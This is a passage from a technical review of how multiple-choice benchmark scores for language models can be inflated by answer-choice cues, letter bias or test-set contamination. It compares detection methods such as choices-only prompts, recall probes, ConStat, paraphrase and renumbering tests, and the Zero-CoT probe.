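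People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style may reveal the answer. To check, Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, a model with much less pretraining, on the options alone. It scored 0.721 on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. The cues in HellaSwag could therefore account for all of LLaMA-2's result. On ARC, the larger models' advantage probably came from pretraining, where they could have learned science or memorized the items.

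### Correcting for a preferred letter

A model that favors one letter can score above 25% without reading the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports results from choices-only prompts on questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. In the main test set of 8,128 items, the answer is A 29% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the items and scored 29.2%.

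To calculate the accuracy expected from a model's letter preferences alone, Ovcharov multiplies the fraction of items on which the model picks each letter by the fraction on which that letter is correct, then adds the four products. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.005 above its expected accuracy of 0.287. GPT-5.6 scored 0.515, which was 0.265 above its expected accuracy.

A cleaner method is to put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and average the four accuracies. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy for each position equals how often it picks that position. Those four rates add up to 1, so the average is exactly 0.25, however strongly the model prefers one position. On 400 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.122 with the correct option first and 0.650 with it last, which shows a strong preference for the last position. Its average across all four positions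 was 0.357, so it was also using the content of the options.

Models may also refuse to guess, which makes the score too low. Telling the model to use any strategy necessary reduces this problem. The evaluator should also report how often the model gave no answer.

### Three prompts that only memory can answer

To test for memorization, Balepur and colleagues designed prompts whose options give no clue to which letter is correct. The table shows these prompts for the item about trees.

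| Prompt | Question | Options A to D | What could produce the right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices-only | Hidden | Oil, coal, trees, aluminum | A cue, recall, knowledge, or an inferred question |
| Correct option repeated | Shown | Trees, trees, trees, trees | Recall of the letter |
| Empty options | Shown | Four letters with no text | Recall of the letter |
| No options | Shown | None | Recall of the letter |

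Even a model that understands the question perfectly has no reason to answer C in the last three rows. If its accuracy on such prompts exceeds the majority baseline, it must have memorized items together with their answer letters. Across the four models and three benchmarks, accuracy on these prompts exceeded the baseline only once, and barely. Balepur and colleagues found no evidence of memorization strong enough to explain the choices-only scores.

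The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the prompts detect memory of the answer's letter, not its text. Suppose a model learned from a web page that the answer to this question is "trees". When all four options are "trees", that memory doesn't help it choose a letter. In the choices-only prompt, the same model might associate the list of oil, coal, trees and aluminum with "trees" and pick it. The prompts also start from the question, while a choices-only prompt starts from the options, and a model may recall an item from only one of them.

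Balepur and colleagues concede that a developer could train a model on the test set with the options shuffled, and that these prompts would not detect it. They assume nobody did this deliberately. But a quiz site that reorders the options, or a page that gives the answer without a letter, could have the same effect by accident. The near-null result is good evidence that these four models had not memorized the official answer letters, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of memorization.

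### Breaking up the set of options

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, concluded the opposite, that contamination is the main reason models succeed without the question. They tested 17 open-weight models on six benchmarks, and many did far better than chance from the answer choices alone. InternLM-2.5-7B got 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question and 89.2% with it.

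They first shuffled the options, which made almost no difference. On ARC, the models' average fell from 38.4% to 38.2%. This fits the near-null result above, as neither study found that models were relying on a memorized letter. It also means that any recall behind these scores is of text, and the three prompts can't detect that kind of recall.

Next, Cao and colleagues kept each correct option and replaced the three wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same benchmark. Qwen2-72B's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They suspected that the models had memorized particular combinations of options.

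*Artifacts or Abduction* reports a similar result but explains it differently. In its experiment, the models classified each option separately as true or false. If a model classified the correct option and one other as true, it scored 0.5 for the item, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when given all four options together. Balepur and colleagues took this as a sign that models compare the options with one another.

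Both explanations fit both experiments. If the options listed with "trees" are replaced by a kidney, a scatterplot and a rubber boot, a model can no longer recognize a memorized list. It also can't infer the question or identify trees as the only renewable resource among the original options.

### Contaminating a model on purpose

Cao and colleagues then trained models on increasing numbers of test items and measured their choices-only accuracy. Accuracy correlated with the number of items at 0.94 on MMLU, 0.99 on CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart) and 0.93 on HellaSwag. Contamination can clearly raise choices-only accuracy. However, each model trained on its test items four times, which is probably more repetition than most leaked items get. Training on test items also teaches a model the benchmark's cues, which would produce a similar correlation.

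To separate recall of test items from the use of cues in the answer choices, researchers took 30 subjects from each of two benchmarks. They trained a model on the test items from 15 of each 30 and used the other 15 as a control.

| Benchmark and model | Trained subjects, before and after (%) | Untrained subjects, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 30.8 → 63.1 | 27.7 → 36.5 |
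| CMMLU, LLaMA-3-8B | 33.3 → 62.9 | 32.0 → 34.4 |

The model gained 8.8 points on the MMLU subjects it wasn't trained on. It can't have recalled those items, so the gain must come from something else, such as cues or familiarity with the format. It gained 32.3 points on the trained subjects, and the difference of 23.5 points is due to recall and any cues peculiar to those subjects. On CMMLU, the difference is 27.2 points. Splitting the items at random within each subject would have been a better control, because both halves would then contain cues from the same subjects.

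Cao and colleagues also turned the choices-only prompt into a contamination detector called OPD, which shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item as contaminated if the model picks the correct option at least twice. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 5,000 HellaSwag items and tested whether OPD could distinguish these from 5,000 MMLU items. It got an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.80, but a rule that recognized HellaSwag's style would have scored 1.0. The model could also have learned HellaSwag's cues from the 5,000 items, as T5-Large did from the training split, and OPD would then flag HellaSwag items that the model had never seen. A fair test would compare the HellaSwag items used in training with others that were not.

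The two studies' evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. One found no sign of memorized letters in four released models, and the other found that deliberate contamination can produce high choices-only scores. Neither measured how much of a released model's score comes from recall. Running the three recall-only prompts on Cao and colleagues' contaminated models would help to interpret the first study's near-null result. If those models stayed at chance on the prompts while scoring 63% from the choices, the near-null result would be almost no evidence against contamination. If they did much better than chance on the prompts, it would be stronger evidence.

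### Working out the missing question

*Artifacts or Abduction* also tested whether models can reconstruct the question. The model wrote a question to fit the options, then answered it. This worked about as well as the choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU. In 11 of 12 cases, it worked better than giving the model a random question from the benchmark.

Balepur and colleagues read 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 saw only the answer choices to an ARC question, wrote a question to fit them, and reached the right answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question the model had written. Of those questions, 42% had the same meaning as the original, which meant that they tested the same knowledge, even if the wording was very different.

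*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) followed this up by testing 12 newer models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). GPT-5 scored 0.557 on ARC from the choices alone. Letting models reason before answering improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they had only the choices, and in 25 of 36 when they also had the question. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning much longer but improved its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

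The written reasoning gives some indication of how the models chose. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 ARC traces from three models by the strategies in them:

- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that are inaccurate
- naming properties that some options share
- guessing the question
- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

A trace could contain several of these. On ARC, shallow cues went with wrong answers, and on MMLU no strategy predicted success or failure.

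When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. Much of this gap would exist even if guessing the question didn't help, because a model that has settled on a wrong option usually infers a question that fits that option, and such a question rarely matches the original. For example, *Artifacts or Abduction* has an item with the options aluminum, copper, plastic and water. LLaMA-2 inferred that the question asked for the best conductor and chose copper, but the real question asked which was least likely to let electricity flow. Comparing traces that guess the question with traces that don't is a better test of whether guessing helps. In a regression on ARC, Balepur and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the two (p = 0.91).

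The matches could also come from recall. A model that has stored a whole item might retrieve the question from the options, much as a completion probe retrieves the end of an item from its beginning. Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule out leakage, but point out that no inferred question was identical to the original. That is only weak evidence against leakage, because a model can remember an item without remembering every word. In one of the 2024 examples, the original question asked for the best way to determine "whether two people are related", and Phi-2's version differed only in using "if" instead of "whether". That looks like memory, but Phi-2 could also have inferred the question, because the options were to compare the people's blood types, handwriting, genes or fingerprints, and few other questions fit those options.

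The reasoning traces can't be used to tell whether a model recalled the answer or inferred it from the choices, either. They passed three checks: models usually kept the same answer after reasoning was added, over 90% of the time GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen, and models either mentioned or reacted to odd changes in the options, such as a duplicate. But none of the checks used items that a model was known to have memorized, so a model could have recalled the answer and then written a plausible derivation of it.

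Neither study ran the choices-only prompt on fresh items, where recall can't help the model. Doing so would show how much of the score comes from recall. If GPT-5 scored 0.54 on fresh ARC-style items and its successful guesses still matched the question about 80% of the time, recall would explain almost none of its original 0.557. If it scored 0.35, recall would probably account for around 20 points, provided the new items were as easy to guess from their options as the old ones.

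### A recall test on exam questions

Ovcharov's study of the Ukrainian exam comes closer to such a test. The exam authority published all 11,990 questions with answers in July 2024, so later models could have trained on them. Ovcharov showed the options to Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight random orders and removed the items it answered correctly at least five times. Haiku then scored 0.204 on the remaining 8,128 items, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.515 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.493.

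The first check for recall used GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023. Its accuracy was 0.012 above what its preference for certain answer letters would produce, compared with 0.240 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. We would expect this gap if the newer model recalled the test items, but GPT-4o is also much less capable, so the comparison can't show whether recall or capability explains the gap.

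In the second check, which followed TS-Guessing, each model had to reproduce a hidden wrong option. This tests recall better than asking for the correct answer, because an examiner invents the wrong options and nobody can derive their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost exactly in 8.6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 6.4% and GPT-4o in 1.0%, although GPT-4o refused most of the requests. These results make some exposure to the test questions plausible.

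Ovcharov then compared choices-only accuracy on the items that a model could reproduce with its accuracy on the rest. If the scores came from recall, accuracy should be higher on the reproduced items. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 3 points lower, with a 95% interval from 20 points lower to 14 points higher. The interval is wide, but Gemini reproduced fewer than one item in ten, so even a 14-point advantage would add only about 1 point to its overall score. The probe may miss items that a model remembers less exactly, and Ovcharov didn't run it on GPT-5.6, which had the largest excess.

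Knowledge of the law is a plausible alternative explanation. In one item, about what a child under 14 may do independently, two of the options are to perform "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". The first is the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, so a model that has learned the code can recognize it without the question. Ovcharov notes that testing a model as capable as the newest ones, but with training data from before July 2024, would show which explanation is right, and that no such model was available.

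### Whether choices-only success is a flaw

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) take the stricter view that any success without the question casts doubt on what a multiple-choice score measures. They argue that people use language models to produce answers, while a multiple-choice test measures whether a model can separate a right answer from wrong ones, which is easier. A classifier they trained on the choices alone got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, where guessing gets 10%.

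Their alternative, *answer matching*, removes the options. The tested model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. On MATH problems, they compared each grading method with a rule-based check of the model's written answers, using Scott's π, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Answer matching with a small model scored 0.97 and multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options. On questions from GPQA, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the options were removed.

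Many multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for answer matching because they don't have a single answer unless the options are shown. Removing these questions cut Chandak and colleagues' datasets by more than half. Answer matching also doesn't protect against contamination, because a model that has memorized "trees" as the answer can write "trees". Producing an answer is harder than recognizing one, so a fall in accuracy without the options doesn't measure how much the model used cues.

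Balepur and Rudinger (2024) take a more lenient view in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* A model that can answer without the question may still use it, just as an NLI model that can do without the premise may still use the premise. They built 820 items in pairs from six commonsense and science benchmarks. Both items in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different questions with different answers, so a model that ignores the question can get only 50%. The ranking of 12 models was nearly the same on the original benchmarks and the paired items, with a Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings) of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt.

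This is good evidence that no model's rank depended mainly on the choices. The choices could still have affected the scores, because the ranking would stay the same if all 12 models gained a similar amount from them. The paired items also reuse the original questions, so a model could still answer them from memory.

Balepur and colleagues (2025) argue that some choices-only strategies are not flaws, because eliminating false statements and inferring the question take knowledge that the test is meant to measure. Their checking tool, BenchMarker, therefore flags a shortcut only when the inferred question differs from the original. As a result, it would pass an item whose question the model had memorized.

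Which view is right depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If a model succeeds with only the choices because it recognizes the wording of the Civil Code, that is not a serious problem for a claim about legal knowledge, since the wording is part of Ukrainian law, but it is a problem for a claim that the model can apply the law to a case, since the prompt left out the case. Recall of the test item is a problem for both claims, so it is the most important explanation to rule out.

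Deleting the items that a model can solve from the choices alone does not reliably fix the problem. Ovcharov's filter left plenty of cues that stronger models could use. It also pushed Haiku below chance, because it kept the items on which the option Haiku tended to pick was wrong. When Cao and colleagues removed such items from HellaSwag, average accuracy fell by 22.8 points, but removing items that are easy for models will lower accuracy whatever made them easy. Changing the format can work better. In LEXam, a set of law exam questions, the options refer to statements in the question (for example, "i and iii"), and models scored at chance without the question.

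### A decision procedure

1. Run the choices-only prompt with the correct option in each position in turn, and average the results. If the average is no better than chance, the model isn't getting the answers from the options alone. It may still have memorized the items and need the question to recall them.
2. Train a small classifier on the choices, using items that don't overlap with those it is tested on. If it does about as well as the model, cues are enough to explain the score, although the model may be doing something else.
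3. If the model does clearly better than the classifier, look for recall. Hide a wrong option and ask the model to reproduce it, and run the same probe on an older model as a control. Then check whether choices-only accuracy is higher on the items that the model can reproduce. Don't rely on the three recall-only prompts alone.
4. Run the choices-only prompt on fresh items with the same format, subjects and writing instructions. If accuracy falls and the new items are equally guessable, the difference is the best estimate of recall. If it holds, recall is not needed to explain the score.
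5. If accuracy holds on fresh items and the classifier still does poorly, the model is probably using knowledge or inferring the question. Decide whether that undermines the particular claim that the benchmark score is meant to support.
6. Before subtracting anything from the ordinary score, test the model with the question restored, on pairs of items with the same options and different answers.

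## Rewording and renumbering test items

An evaluator can also test for memorization by changing the items without changing the task and running the model again. A model that relied on memory may score lower, and the size of the drop depends on what the change disturbs.

### What each change disturbs

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) give three versions of a GSM8K problem. In the original, Jack's stack of six books is 12 inches thick and 80 pages make an inch, so the average book has 160 pages. In the paraphrase, Maria has a pile of tomes with the same measurements, so the answer is still 160. In the renumbered version, Emily has five notebooks in a 15-inch stack and 90 pages make an inch, so the answer is 270. A model that has memorized the answer 160 may still get the paraphrase right, but repeating that answer would be wrong for the renumbered version.

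Multiple-choice items allow two more changes. In the ARC item with the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, the evaluator can move the correct answer, "trees", from C to A, or replace it with "none of the others", which is then correct because the other three options are wrong.

| Change | Memorized wording | Memorized answer | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Disturbed | Still correct | Survives unless the rewording removes it |
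| Reordered options | Question intact, list of options disturbed | Text still correct, letter usually wrong | Survives unless the cue is the position |
| New names and numbers, same structure | Partly intact | Wrong | Survives unless it depends on the numbers |
| Correct option replaced by "none of the others" | Question intact, one option changed | Text no longer available, letter still correct if the position stays the same | Lost if it was in the correct option |

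A paraphrase can accidentally remove an annotation artifact. If "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "A woman refuses payment for all her sticks", a model that relied on the word "not" may get the item wrong. To check for this, the evaluator can train a partial-input classifier on the original training split and test it on the reworded items. If its accuracy holds, the artifacts it uses have survived, and they are unlikely to explain a fall in the suspect model's score.

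### When the changed item is harder

The main confound is that a changed item may be harder. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) studied this with addition problems, where difficulty is easy to control. They phrased each of 1,000 sums in seven ways. Llama-2 7B did much better with "Find the sum of" than with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". It also did much worse as the numbers got longer.

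They then trained the model on 700 of the sums, each in one wording. For some lengths, it did better on certain wordings of sums it had never seen than on other wordings of sums it had trained on. The choice of wording can therefore affect scores more than contamination does. Changing an item can also make it easier, which would hide contamination.

Rewording can also lower scores on real benchmarks when there is no contamination. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, report that clean Llama-2 models lost about 21 points on a reworded HellaSwag. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test set lost no more than that. The rewording had made HellaSwag's endings harder for every model.

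GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known renumbering study, made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models it tested tended to do worse on the variants, which it took as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others, and only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of those eight.

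A non-significant result doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, the standard error at 80% accuracy can be as large as 4 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points. But the retest shows that an evaluator has to match the size of the numbers in the original and altered problems before attributing a drop to memorization.

### Subtracting a reference model's drop

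The usual correction is to give the same original and changed items to a reference model and subtract its drop:

excess drop = (suspect's original score − suspect's changed score) − (reference's original score − reference's changed score)

Suppose the suspect model scores 84% on the original items and 66% on the paraphrases, a drop of 18 points, while the reference model goes from 70% to 57%, a drop of 13. Only the 5-point difference between the drops needs an explanation specific to the suspect model.

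Xiao and Cheng tested this correction on Llama-2 models with known contamination. Eight models trained on the original test items with default settings had an average excess of 18.7 points. With a single pass through the items, the average was 6.2 points. Two models trained only on the benchmark's training split had an average excess of −1.2 points, so that training did not show up as test-set contamination after the correction.

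Rewording the items did not reveal contamination in the eight models that had trained on a paraphrased test set. Their excess was −9.1 points, because they had memorized the paraphrases and did relatively well on them. Comparing their scores on the paraphrases with their scores on newly generated items did reveal the contamination, with a gap of 33.4 points.

The correction assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points. This assumption fails if their scores are far apart. A reference model that scores 30% on four-option questions can lose only about 5 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, however hard the changed items are. The reference model should therefore be about as accurate as the suspect model.

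*VAR-MATH* (2025) changed the numbers in competition problems and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one set fell by 38.5%, compared with 2.6% and 7.2% for two other models. Memorization is a plausible explanation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce much of MATH-500. But it is a base model, and the other two had further training in reasoning, so they may also be better at handling new numbers.

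Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased items. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination raises scores but rarely changes the order of models. The paraphrased ranking is weak support for this, since a model can still recall a memorized answer when the item is paraphrased. A ranking on newly generated items is better evidence, and its correlation with the original was 0.972. Neither comparison can detect contamination that raises every model's score equally.

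### ConStat

A single reference model may be unusual, so it is safer to use many. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this into a statistical test. They define a model M as δ-contaminated on a benchmark D, relative to a reference benchmark R, if

S_D(M) − H(S_R(M)) > δ

where S_D(M) and S_R(M) are the model's scores on the two benchmarks, and H converts a score on R into the score one would expect on D. The test works as follows:

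1. Score a set of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. This curve is H.
3. Score the suspect model on R, use the curve to find its expected score on D, and subtract this from its actual score on D.
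4. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the reference models and the items. This gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the true excess is no larger than δ, which is usually set to zero.

In their worked example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which the curve H converts to an expected 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated effect is 35 points. Using a curve avoids assuming that weak and strong models lose the same number of points on harder items.

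The reference benchmark determines what ConStat can detect. Dekoninck and colleagues used paraphrases of the original items, new items that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same style, and a different benchmark for the same task. They tried the first two on models they had contaminated by training them on half of a benchmark. With paraphrases, ConStat flagged 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. With new items, it flagged 60 of 61 models, including those that had trained on paraphrases. The estimates from new items also agreed closely with the true effect of contamination, which the researchers measured by comparing each model's scores on the two halves.

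Among the GSM8K models that ConStat flagged using paraphrased items, the estimated score inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when ConStat used new items instead. Paraphrasing therefore revealed less than half of the inflation. The models that the paraphrase test missed had either trained on paraphrases or seen the test items only once. Dekoninck and colleagues consider both cases more likely in practice than repeated training on the exact items.

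They then tested each reference model in turn, leaving it out of the reference set. Paraphrases flagged none of them. New items flagged Mistral-7B-v0.1 on GSM8K, where about 8 of its 39 points appeared to be inflation, and Llama-3-70B on ARC, with an effect of about 7 points.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that ConStat needs a defensible reference and provides statistical, not causal, evidence. If the reference models are also contaminated, the test measures only how much more the suspect model gained from contamination than they did.

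### Whether ConStat would flag a model that uses cues

ConStat defines contamination by its effect, as inflated performance that doesn't generalize. A model could meet this definition without having seen a single test item. Suppose a model has learned SNLI's cues from the training split, and the reference models haven't. Whether ConStat flags it depends on the reference benchmark:

- If the paraphrases keep the negations and the typical lengths, the model keeps its advantage and passes. If they remove those cues, it loses more than the reference models do, and ConStat reports the kind of contamination that Dekoninck and colleagues consider the worst.
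- New items written under the old instructions probably contain the same cues, so the model passes. GPT-4's version of SNLI had even stronger cues than the original, and the model might score higher on it than the reference models' results would predict.
- On a different NLI benchmark without these cues, the model loses its advantage and ConStat flags it.

ConStat does not flag a model for using annotation artifacts if the reference benchmark contains the same artifacts, about as often and about as predictive of the answers as in the original. Nor does it flag the model if the reference models use the artifacts just as much. An evaluator who wants ConStat to detect only memorization should choose new items that preserve the artifacts, and check with a partial-input classifier that they do.

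A contamination flag is much harder to interpret when it comes from comparing scores on two different benchmarks. Phi-2's GSM8K score was 36 points higher than predicted from its MathQA score. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the difference in format was responsible, because MathQA is multiple choice and required an immediate answer, while GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning. Training on similar problems could also produce such a gap, as with the Olmo 3 models that improved on unseen MuSR items.

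A test that uses new items can also flag a model that was never exposed to the original ones. By this measure, the top three 7B models on a public leaderboard in May 2024 had GSM8K scores about 9 points too high. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that people may have tried many merged models and kept those with the highest benchmark scores, which would inflate scores even without training on the test items.

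### LeakScale

In Singh's LeakScale experiment from September 2026, mentioned earlier, the gain from exposure persisted after paraphrasing. The experiment contains 2,048 task families, half SQL database queries and half short Python programs. In each family, the model sees a task with one value missing, a unique key, and four candidate values. A private record states which value belongs to the key, and the model cannot work this out from the task. Before testing any model, Singh ran the program with each candidate and kept only families where exactly one candidate passed every hidden check.

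For both Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, Singh trained two *adapters* per programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Singh trained adapter A on the private records for half of the families and adapter B on the records for the other half, with the same general training data for both. So for every family, one adapter was trained on its record and the other wasn't. The gain from exposure is the difference in accuracy between the two adapters on the same family, so it can't come from some families being easier.

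Each family has three forms: the exact task, a paraphrase, and a structural change that renames the tables and columns or the data fields. The table shows the gain from exposure in percentage points. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing.

| Model and language | Exact task | Paraphrase | Structural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
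| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |
| Mean | +6.33 | +6.28 | +4.05 |

All 12 of the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. A small drop after rewording does not rule out contamination. If an evaluator had tested the exposed adapters on the exact tasks and the paraphrases, using the unexposed adapters as the reference, the average excess drop would have been 6.33 − 6.28, or 0.05 points, and the evaluator would have found no contamination. With the structural change, the excess drop would have been 2.28 points, about a third of the true effect.

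The size of these gains is specific to the experiment. The exposure came from fine-tuning on data that contained each record 32 times in each of two formats. Singh also ran the adapters at only 28 to 44% of full strength. These conditions are unlike a web crawl in which a test item appears a few times, and Singh doesn't offer the results as an estimate of web contamination.

The key also stayed the same in all three forms, so the rewordings never changed the text most closely tied to the answer. An ordinary benchmark question has no such key, so paraphrasing it might disrupt recall more.

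### Twenty remedies compared

A controlled comparison on ordinary questions addresses that last doubt. The researchers behind *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* took ten models that had passed their contamination checks and trained them on the test items of five benchmarks. In the milder of two versions, they mixed the items with 20,000 unrelated examples and made a single pass. They then tried 20 ways of updating the benchmarks and measured two properties of each:

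- *Fidelity* is the share of items on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the updated version.
- *Resistance* is the share of updated items on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination.

The table shows some of the results for MMLU and for RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. The resistance values are for the milder contamination.

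| Update | Fidelity, MMLU | Resistance, MMLU | Resistance, RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.773 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.710 |
| Reordered options | 0.814 | 0.891 | – |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.966 |
| Several changes combined (MPA) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.871 |
| New questions in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | – |

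RepliQA's questions contain no artificial key, and the models saw them only once. Contamination still changed the result on 29.1% of the original items, and on 22.7% after synonym replacement. Translating the items into Chinese and back made almost no difference. These results support LeakScale's conclusion, although the models were again exposed to the items through fine-tuning.

Translation into Chinese cut the changed results on RepliQA to 3.4% but had no effect on MMLU, possibly because many of the changes on MMLU didn't come from recall. Resistance counts every item whose result changes, and the clean models had no extra training, so the measure includes any general effect of fine-tuning. A control group trained only on the unrelated examples would have helped separate that effect from recall.

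No meaning-preserving update raised resistance significantly above that of the original items on all five benchmarks. New questions did better on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried them. The highest resistance on MMLU was 0.971, for questions about basic facts related to the original question, but their fidelity was only 0.655. If a clean model already answers most of these questions correctly, contamination can correct few answers, which would by itself raise resistance.

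Reordering MMLU's options alone changed the clean models' results on 18.6% of the items, so one changed result after a reordering is very weak evidence of memorization. Heavier rewriting can also change the correct answer. For example, MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a longer question about elections in the United States, for which the original answer was no longer correct.

The researchers conclude that no existing update combines high fidelity with high resistance. Low fidelity matters more for identifying which items a model has memorized than for estimating a total, because an evaluator estimating a total can subtract a reference model's drop to account for a change in average difficulty.

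### Replacing the correct option with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, wanted a change that works for multiple-choice questions in any subject and removes the memorized answer completely. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 13,346 MMLU questions. As a control, they used 950 unpublished questions from a Spanish university entrance exam. They tested models on both sets in English and Spanish.

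Every model lost accuracy. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops were probably answering from memory.

The scores below chance are a problem for that interpretation. A model that can't use a memorized answer and has nothing else to go on should guess, and score about 25%. To score 9%, GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this is because "none of the others" is common in multiple-choice tests but usually wrong. The replacement therefore removes the answer and adds a misleading cue.

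The private exam is a useful control because the models can't have memorized its questions, yet they still lost 50% of their accuracy on it. Most of the drop on MMLU therefore has some other cause. Only the difference of about 7 percentage points could reflect contamination, and even that is uncertain because the two tests differ in subject and difficulty.

The translations don't support the memorization account either. If models recalled the original text, their scores should drop more in the questions' original language. The average drop on MMLU was slightly smaller in the original English (56.9%) than in Spanish (58.4%), and on the Spanish exam it was about the same in both languages.

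The format is also harder for reasons other than contamination. A model can often answer an ordinary question by recognizing the right option, but here it has to reject every other option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports a similar fall, from 63.2% to 28.5%, when "None of the Above" was correct. Fine-tuning raised the lower figure to 57.7%. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the format caused most of the fall, although fine-tuning may partly have taught the models to pick "None of the Above" more often.

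All these models are old, and the ones trained to reason before answering were among the least affected. An evaluator who uses this test today should make the same replacement in a private set of similar questions and report only the difference between the drops on the two sets.

### Cutting off the reasoning

A renumbering test can miss memorization when a model reasons through the problems. Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K problems that the model's developers had confirmed were in its training data. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it solved 95.8% of the original problems and 96.2% of the renumbered versions. The comparison showed no sign of memorization because the model could work out the new answers.

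The Zero-CoT Probe, proposed in May 2026, makes a model answer immediately, without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). With open-weight models, the evaluator starts the response with "The final answer is:" for the model to complete. With other models, the evaluator adds an instruction to give only the answer. The probe then compares accuracy on the original items with accuracy on the renumbered ones.

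| Model and items | Original (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Renumbered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K training items | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training items | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training items | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, unseen items | 16.0 | – | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, unseen items | 23.3 | – | 22.2 |

The unseen items come from GSM1k, which appeared after both models' training cutoffs. Renumbering these items made little difference, so it doesn't seem to make problems harder in general. Human raters also judged the original and renumbered versions equally difficult for 93 of 100 GSM8K problems and 94 of 100 MATH problems. Paraphrases kept much of the originals' advantage, so the models had linked the answer to more than the exact wording.

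The probe also worked after reinforcement learning, which weakens many other detectors. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on paraphrases of half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. On a sample of 1,000 problems from the trained half, the model answered 26.7% of the originals and 16.7% of the renumbered versions without reasoning. The untrained half showed no clear gap.

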